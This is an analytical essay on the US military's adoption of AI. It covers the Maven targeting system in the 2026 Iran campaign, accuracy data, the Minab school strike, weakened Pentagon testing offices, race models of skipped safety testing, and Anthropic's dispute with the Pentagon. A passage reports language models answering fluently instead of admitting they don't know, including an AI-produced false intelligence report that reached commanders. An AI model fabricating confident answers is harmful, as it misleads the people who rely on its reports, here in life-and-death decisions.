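The rail gun never reached the fleet, but US forces used the Maven Smart System, their main AI system for choosing targets, throughout Operation Epic Fury. That air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and by March every regional command had Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven is therefore the best test of the third and fourth premises, that battlefield AI offers the advantages guns once did and that armies will field it before it is reliable.

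### Maven from sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data, took over. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, recounts that its founding director wanted one digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, not just a tool for labelling video. The idea was controversial within his own team, but it became the Maven Smart System.

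CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven works. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher. Maven combines the video with data from satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 such sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, search the video and put a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

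The launcher now appears on the same map as friendly units and civilian areas. When a user selects it as a target, another algorithm proposes aircraft or missile units that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, time to strike and fuel. Once someone with the authority approves the strike, the user sends the order from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites.

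Staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems, copying information from one to the next. Drew Cukor, the founding director, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

Claude, Anthropic's large language model, entered the system after Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks. It is used after objects are detected and before a human decides whether to strike. Staff can question it in ordinary language, give it documents to analyse, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026) goes further in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writing that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists after each round of strikes. CSIS is more cautious about what Claude does, because some of the evidence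 CSIS uses comes from Palantir's demonstrations, one of which showed an imagined scenario.

Maven doesn't have the gun's low price, but it saves skilled labour. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing fire. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the pace of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* credits the same exercises with much of Maven's development, because soldiers and software companies worked on it together there. An army can evidently learn some things by using a system outside war, at least about how to run a headquarters.

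### How accurate Maven is

The only accuracy figures in wide circulation date from 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) takes them from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the training images came disproportionately from deserts, so the software also did worse elsewhere.

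No newer figure appears to be public. The models have had two years to improve. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, insists that his office tests them diligently, but it has not published the results.

The 24-point gap between analysts, at 84 percent, and the software, at 60 percent, makes the software look worse than it is, because analysts can't look at every image. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. If analysts have time for 5 percent of the images and find 84 percent of the launchers in them, they find about 4 percent of all the launchers. Software that searches every image and finds 60 percent of the launchers does far better overall, even though an analyst would do better on any one image.

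The 60 percent figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter more for deciding whom to bomb. Suppose the footage shows 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries. If the software recognises 60 of the launchers and mistakes 2 percent of the lorries for launchers, it marks 260 vehicles, and 200 of them are lorries. An analyst who trusts the yellow boxes would be wrong about three times in four. Checking each box carefully can remove most of these mistakes.

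Camouflage lowers the score further. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### Operation Epic Fury

Two numbers appear in almost every account of AI in the Iran war, and both come from American officials. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the United States had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (*US Reveals Epic Fury*). On 8 April, the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence sites. Stanley repeated the White House figure in May and credited Maven (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

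It is hard to say how much of this pace came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at a little more than double that of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, when staff had none of this software. The tenfold figure seems to describe how many targets staff could process, while the twofold figure describes how many strikes the forces carried out. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach and how many targets officers had listed in advance. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the tempo as more than humans could have managed alone, but the comparison with 2003 makes that doubtful.

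Maven's speed probably did not limit the campaign after the first day. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the military, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The 13,000 targets average about 340 a day, so on most days the staff could have worked more slowly and checked more.

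They still used the software heavily. During the campaign, Maven's peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 percent to about 20 billion. CSIS's figures imply that Maven had about 80,000 users by then, so the average would be 250,000 tokens per user on the peak day. Breaking Defense gives roughly the same number as the daily limit for a heavy civilian user writing code. Automatic processes that feed in whole documents probably account for much of Maven's use.

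According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot and that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Manson does not dispute that commanders decide, but in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) she worried that the work leading up to the decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

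Fast targeting did not win the war. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Cooper was telling Washington by July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven did its job of processing targets, so this is not evidence that it malfunctioned. But an army that judges such a system by the number of targets it produces will think it is working well regardless of how the war is going.

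### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from O'Connor's 156, including 120 children, to Iranian state media's 182. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of it.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the preliminary military inquiry found officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite pictures had shown for years that the site had changed. It had walls and a separate entrance by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and playground markings.

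One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database, so the officers planning the strike never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times and adds that the intelligence agency was late in replacing its old database. Three sources also told CNN that people had repeatedly urged senior officials to re-verify old intelligence before the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

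Whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. It also pointed out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the building was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with earlier ones.

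Officials who had worked on the internal review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Erfan's newsletter is hostile to the Trump administration, and his headline claims more than the officials did. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

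EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Maven recommended the site as a target, again citing Bloomberg. Even if it did, the software's reasoning may not have been at fault, because a program that ranks military sites will rank a school if its database lists the school as one. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and in a CNN report that KEYT carried, an official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years.

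The evidence so far points to an old record and two databases that did not share information. Nobody has shown that an AI model misread a picture or invented a target. But both sets of officials may be right, because staff can rely too much on a system that is working as designed if they believe it performs a check that it does not. No accuracy test of Maven's vision models would have revealed this form of automation bias.

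The pace also mattered. If twenty people, the size of the cell in the Army's exercises, each work a twelve-hour shift, they have 240 hours in total. Spread over 1,000 targets, that is about 14 minutes for each, including every step from first detection to approval. Central Command presumably had many more people, but the smaller staff that makes Maven attractive also means fewer people who might have looked at the school again. If one record in a thousand were out of date and nobody caught it, 13,000 targets would include 13 such sites.

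### How often language models guess

A language model can also fail by answering fluently when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October), it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. Astra and Opus 5.5 were running at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

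Astra's 59 percent is not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose, for example, that each model knows the answer to 60 questions in 100.

| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

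An officer using the first model would have to doubt more than a quarter of what he read. With the last, he would get fewer answers but could trust nearly all of them. Kane and Chaudhry rely on HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Its figures are too old to be a good guide to current models, though error rates still vary widely between models.

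The model inside Maven can change. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If a headquarters replaces a model that rarely guesses with one that guesses half the time, its staff may trust the new model as much as they trusted the old one. After the opposite change, they may keep distrusting a model that now rarely guesses.

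Trivia questions are an imperfect test for staff work. A model summarising a report has the text to work from, so it should invent less than one answering from memory, and an officer can check the summary against the report. But staff under pressure also ask for things no document contains, such as what an enemy commander intends. Nobody has published an error rate for a language model working on classified intelligence.

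At least one such error is known to have reached commanders. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with AI, that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military had begun to act on it. A person could have made the same mistake, as intelligence officers have before, but the episode shows how widely a false claim can spread once it is presented as a finished report.

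### Drones and boats that failed

Machines that move by themselves have failed more visibly. During a US Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it from the side and flew over its deck, Reuters reported that August. Some weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support craft towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril had failed in a separate exercise that May, and that sailors had warned of possible deaths.

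These reports show that the faults were basic, but none gives a failure rate, which would require a count of the hours or missions that went well. Operating at sea also raises problems that no collision test covers. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that such ships are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because there are too few pictures to train them on. He also asked what happens when a gull flies into an engine intake with nobody aboard to clear it.

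The clearest American disappointment in the air was the Replicator Initiative. The Pentagon promised in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine, where the jamming was heavier than in their initial tests.

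Small drones' processors are also too limited to run good software. The best object-recognition models that fit on them do about 30 percent worse than in a laboratory. Drone swarms remain immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, whose guidance modules Ukraine buys, called reports of progress on swarms "overstated", although his business depends on drone autonomy.

Buyers seem to agree with him. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. When the Pentagon held a competition for cheap attack drones, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, a Ukrainian design that a pilot steers through a long fibre-optic cable won. The cable defeats jamming, as terminal guidance is meant to, but without AI.

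One new American drone did reach combat quickly. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. Its designers had copied the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had already launched at Ukraine in large numbers, so much of the speed came from another country's years of experience.

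### The eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on his service and on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers to explain why the US military is slow to adopt autonomous drones. His August 2026 paper sorts the causes into eight overlapping barriers.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software that can reason about a scene takes too long to decide on a small drone |
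| Cultural inertia | The Army paired helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones at home |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | American weapons cannot use the Chinese parts that make drones cheap |
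| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance for operations in 2019 |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI update because he was unsure of it |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

The Shadow drone is the most instructive example because Steckler served in a squadron that paired it with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could. The Army kept pairing them for about a decade anyway, and in 2021 it named his squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Slowness alone did not protect the Army from bad choices, because it was as slow to drop a poor drone as it was to adopt better ones.

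Some of the barriers exist for good reason. Accidents grounded the Navy's Fire Scout fleet in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give up the aircraft. If the Navy had shortened its long trials and bought the Fire Scout faster, it would have put more of them on ships.

The paper does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, and its cases are nearly all American drones. Steckler expects a total war against a country such as China to remove most of the barriers, but not the shortage of factories or the technical problems. Ukraine's experience supports him, since the country cut the time to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

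The Pentagon is also behind its own schedule for software. Its January 2026 AI strategy named a set of "pace-setting projects" and required first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has not disclosed the projects' status. The delay contrasts with its rule that new language models must be in use within 30 days of release. Giving staff access to a model is quick, but the demonstrations were supposed to show small teams adapting the technology to near-operational conditions, which takes longer.

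Maven spread fast because few of the eight barriers applied to it. It needed no factory and no Chinese motors, and it runs in headquarters whose staff were already choosing targets. It also kept the existing chain of approval, so nobody had to write new rules for opening fire. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity predicts that such an innovation will spread quickly, although it would have predicted more trouble from the reorganisation that a common map requires.

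Armies may also hold back autonomous machines and press on with targeting software, regardless of which is less reliable, because the machines' failures are easier to see. When an autonomous boat rams another, everyone nearby sees it and the programme slows down, but a wrong entry in a list of targets is much harder to see.

### What is known about Russia and China

Russia has the war experience but publishes little about how its systems perform. Like Ukraine, it makes millions of drones a year, most of them piloted FPV drones. Ukrainians have found Russian drones carrying Nvidia Jetson processors, small computers suited to image recognition, which Russia obtains through grey-market dealers. This shows that Russian engineers are trying to put AI on drones, but not that it works. Russia also used fibre-optic drones on a large scale before Ukraine did, so it too found a way round jamming that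 does not depend on software.

Chinese companies make over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones and many of the parts that other countries need, so China could field cheap drones in numbers the United States cannot match. But it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its army is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which means corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking its data centres. This training suggests that the army expects its rivals to field AI with faults it can exploit.

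Neither government has released a figure comparable to the 60 percent for Maven, and neither has a body like the US Government Accountability Office that would publish one against the government's wishes. American failures appear in this record partly because the United States is more open about them. The other two governments' silence is not evidence that their systems work better or that they have fielded more.

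### Inferior, unreliable or untested

| System | Inferior to what it joins or replaces? | Unreliable? | Untested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image recognition | On a single picture, yes; over all the footage, probably not | Yes, in bad weather and unfamiliar terrain | No, but the last public results are from 2024 |
| Maven's whole targeting process | Faster with fewer staff; accuracy unknown | Unknown | Yes, as far as the public record shows |
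| Language models on staff work | Unknown | Yes, to a degree that depends on the model | Yes, on classified material |
| Ukraine's guided drones | No, by most estimates | Somewhat, and failures may be linked | Partly; there is no public count of hits |
| Autonomous boats | Yes, at avoiding collisions and spotting animals | Yes | Testing is under way and is finding faults |

Most of the AI systems here have an advantage over the older method, as the third premise requires, though Maven's advantage is speed and a smaller staff rather than a low price. Early guns were inferior in several ways, and their users knew it. The most common fault of these AI systems is that nobody outside the armed forces, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows how often they are wrong.

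The fourth premise holds for software in headquarters. The United States used Maven in a war when, according to the best public evidence, its vision models scored worse than the analysts they assisted. It also added language models whose error rate on military work was unknown. The premise holds much less well for autonomous boats and aircraft, which the American military has mostly kept in trials or bought in small numbers.

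Maven's missing error rate would not be hard to measure. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine decides. If reviewers picked 300 of the 13,000 targets at random, studied recent pictures of each and found no mistaken site, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent. That would still allow for as many as 130 wrong targets, so they would want a larger sample. Checking 3,000 targets at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, which is about three years' work for one analyst or a few weeks' work for a team of forty.

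## Why pressure to field AI weakens testing and oversight

Forty analysts could measure the error rate of Maven's targets in a few weeks, but the Pentagon has published no such figure. One possible explanation is the fifth premise, that rivalry between states weakens the checks that might have caught AI's faults. Supporting it requires evidence that the checks have weakened and that rivalry is the reason.

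### The testing game

Suppose two rival states each have a new AI system. Each can test its system thoroughly before fielding it, or skip the tests and field it at once. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3. If both skip, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have less reliable systems. If only one skips, it gets 4 for fielding first and the other gets 1.

| One state's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips |
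|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 1 |
| Skip, while others bear the accidents | 4 | 2 |
| Skip, and bear accidents that cost 2 | 2 | 0 |

If accidents do the state no harm, it does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is careless or ignorant, because both can know that testing is worthwhile and still skip it.

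The result changes if a state that skips testing bears the harm from its own accidents. If that harm lowers its payoff by 2, skipping yields 2 or 0 while testing still yields 3 or 1, so both states test. The same is true for any reduction greater than 1.

If a musketeer loaded carelessly, the gun could burst in his hands, and his captain lost a trained man. But such harm encourages careful testing only if it affects the people who decide how much testing to do. The Mark 14 torpedo's faults hurt American submarine crews, not the Navy bureau that had hardly tested it.

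Most of the harm from striking a wrong target falls on the people there. Suppose a mistake does harm worth 10 and the state that made it bears only 5 percent of that, or 0.5. The state is still better off skipping the tests, and would run them only if it bore more than a tenth of the harm.

The Minab strike killed Iranians, while the United States lost two missiles and some of its reputation. Press coverage did bring some of the consequences back to the United States, and Palantir later changed its software. By contrast, a Ukrainian brigade that launches a bad drone loses the drone and may expose its crew. This difference may be one reason there are estimates of drone hit rates but no error rate for Maven's targets.

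### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a harsher version of the game in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and a higher s slows the team down. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. With probability s, the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

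In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will stay behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

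With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, which falls to 50 percent if the enmity is 0.4. The leader takes these risks even though it would bear the full harm of a disaster, because losing to a bitter enemy is almost as bad. Making states bear the harm from their accidents may therefore not be enough to prevent such risk-taking when the rivalry is intense.

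The three researchers also found that teams tend to take more risk when they know more about capabilities, including their own. But they modeled a single contest in which an accident ruins everyone, and a faulty targeting system would not ruin everyone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of a related danger with superhuman AI, a race to the bottom on safety practices. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race.

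In *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that military superiority is not the same as security when the technology is complex and poorly understood, because accidents and unintended effects can spread beyond the state that caused them. Suppose each state's untested system also does its rival harm worth 1. If both skip testing, each now gets 1 instead of 2. Each still does better by skipping, because testing its own system doesn't reduce the harm from its rival's. But both now lose more when neither tests, which supports Danzig's advice that the United States should work with its rivals to prevent accidents.

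In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, objected to calling military AI competition an "arms race". The term usually means that rivals are building up weapons much faster than normal. Scharre argued that military AI took a small share of defence budgets and that AI is a general-purpose technology like computing, not a weapon. He still feared that competition would lead states to cut corners on testing and speed up combat until people lost control of it. His objection to the term therefore doesn't refute the fifth premise.

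Calling the competition to field military AI a race still matters because it makes delays seem more serious. Stopping for a month could lose a race, but armies will keep updating their software for decades, and a month of testing makes little difference over that time.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that industry and some AI safety groups use talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards. They note that Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed limiting the risk of death from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. His limit applied to power stations, not weapons, but it shows that a country can set strict standards while competing with a dangerous enemy.

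### What the Pentagon ordered

The clearest evidence that rivalry affects testing is the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he told the department's senior leaders that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

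He ordered his chief digital and AI officer to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

The strategy also gives officials less reason to test. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports the results every month. Later funding depends mainly on usage and effect on the mission. An official who holds back a model for testing will do badly on speed and may do badly on usage too. Hegseth asked for criteria for "robust experimentation", and a good measure of mission impact would include accuracy. But he set a 90-day deadline for benchmarks of a model's "objectivity", meaning its freedom from ideological tuning, and no deadline for benchmarks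 of its error rate on military work.

Hegseth's claim that the United States already leads weakens his argument for speed. In Armstrong's model, a team with a larger lead can be more careful. If the lead is real, the Pentagon has time for some testing.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives testing more weight. Trump ordered faster adoption of AI but also required that it be reliable and controllable, with "rigorous" measures that include testing. He gave the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

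Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum also requires new models to be in use within a month. That deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text, although the memorandum also has a classified annex. They are right that the memorandum provides no money for testing and does not name an office to do it.

### Who is left to do the testing

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 the number of posts was back up to 45.

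The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Even so, it has nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two before the cuts, though the post counts include administrators and leave out military staff. Some of the 92 programmes would have left the list anyway because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The office also lost its group for emerging technologies but gained new ones for cyber and space.

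GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff had to assess weapons outside their expertise. Officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They worried that the armed services could avoid realistic testing by using a fast purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The auditors identified a higher risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but they did not identify a case in which this had happened.

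The Responsible AI Division, which promotes safe and trustworthy AI, has also shrunk, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026. Officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, according to an audit published in October and summarised in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). They had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

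The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's output after it entered service. The survey covered only ten of at least 378 projects, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. The auditors collected the answers in summer 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the survey cannot measure the strategy's effect either.

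The order of events complicates the fifth premise. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and officials attributed this to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Hegseth justified the cuts at the test office mainly as a way to improve efficiency, promising savings of $300 million a year. Rivalry clearly drove the 2026 strategy, but neglect and cost-cutting had already weakened the offices that might have tested its products.

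Congress has tried to rebuild some of this capacity. Its defence law for 2026 authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a body to oversee AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them. For now, the department relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that companies are also helping to shape policy on testing products they profit from.

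Meanwhile, the department is planning a larger organisation for autonomous weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes guidance that sets deadlines for the command Hegseth proposed in the autumn.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth's argument for speed has a serious basis. In a November 2025 speech he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers go into battle without weapons they need. Soldiers can die because a weapon arrives late, just as they can die because it is faulty, but nobody holds an inquiry into the deaths that earlier delivery would have prevented.

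Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* also quotes him calling barriers to data, testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy relies on learning through use, with soldiers reporting problems within days and engineers sending out corrections faster than the enemy can adapt. Ukraine's drone makers work in much this way, but an error in a target list is harder to notice than a drone's miss.

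Another argument for fielding a new language model quickly is that the old one may be more dangerous. Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 summaries a day, and the old model makes a serious error in 10 percent of them and the new one in 5 percent. If testers hold back the new model for 90 days, the headquarters gets 4,500 more faulty summaries than it would have with the new model.

That calculation depends on knowing that the new model is better at the task. The tests by Artificial Analysis found that models that score well overall can still differ widely in how often they guess. A team could give both models the same 500 old reports and compare the summaries with answers analysts have already checked. That would very probably reveal a gap between 10 percent and 5 percent, and it would not have to take 90 days. The Pentagon's case is therefore strongest against slow tests and gives little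 reason to skip quick ones.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms limited what the military could do with Claude, whether or not anyone had tested it. The company had loosened its terms for national security but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

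Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the events described in the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

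The government argues that elected officials and their commanders, not contractors, answer for how the country fights, and that a company that can limit the use of a system might do so in the middle of a war. In June, Trump made this position general policy in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

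Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. Anthropic's lawyers argue that Hegseth denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

The courts have so far mostly favoured the Pentagon. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. A federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)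 expected the full court to agree. The judges are ruling on what procurement law allows and are not assessing whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that private companies should not make such decisions, but they think the government has a weak claim to be the only judge of proper use while it cannot test what it buys. Both points are sound. Contract terms are a poor substitute for testing because they bar whole categories of use and leave others unexamined. Anthropic's limits did not prevent commanders from using Claude in Maven or measure how well it worked there.

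The dispute also put AI companies in a competition like the one between states. If every company refused to allow autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to negotiate. But when one refuses and eight others are available on classified networks, that company loses its contracts and the military can do nearly as much as before. The Pentagon now has a reason to prefer vendors that set fewer limits, and it has few people to check their products.

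### Automation bias and the time to check

The Pentagon's remaining safeguard is the person who approves each strike. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that is open to interpretation, as a CNN report carried by ABC17 News notes. NSPM-11 called for a new version of the directive by early September. In April, Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America.

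Experiments on automation bias cast doubt on whether a person's approval is enough to catch a machine's mistakes. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that usually prompted them when they needed to act. When the computer failed to prompt them, its users responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

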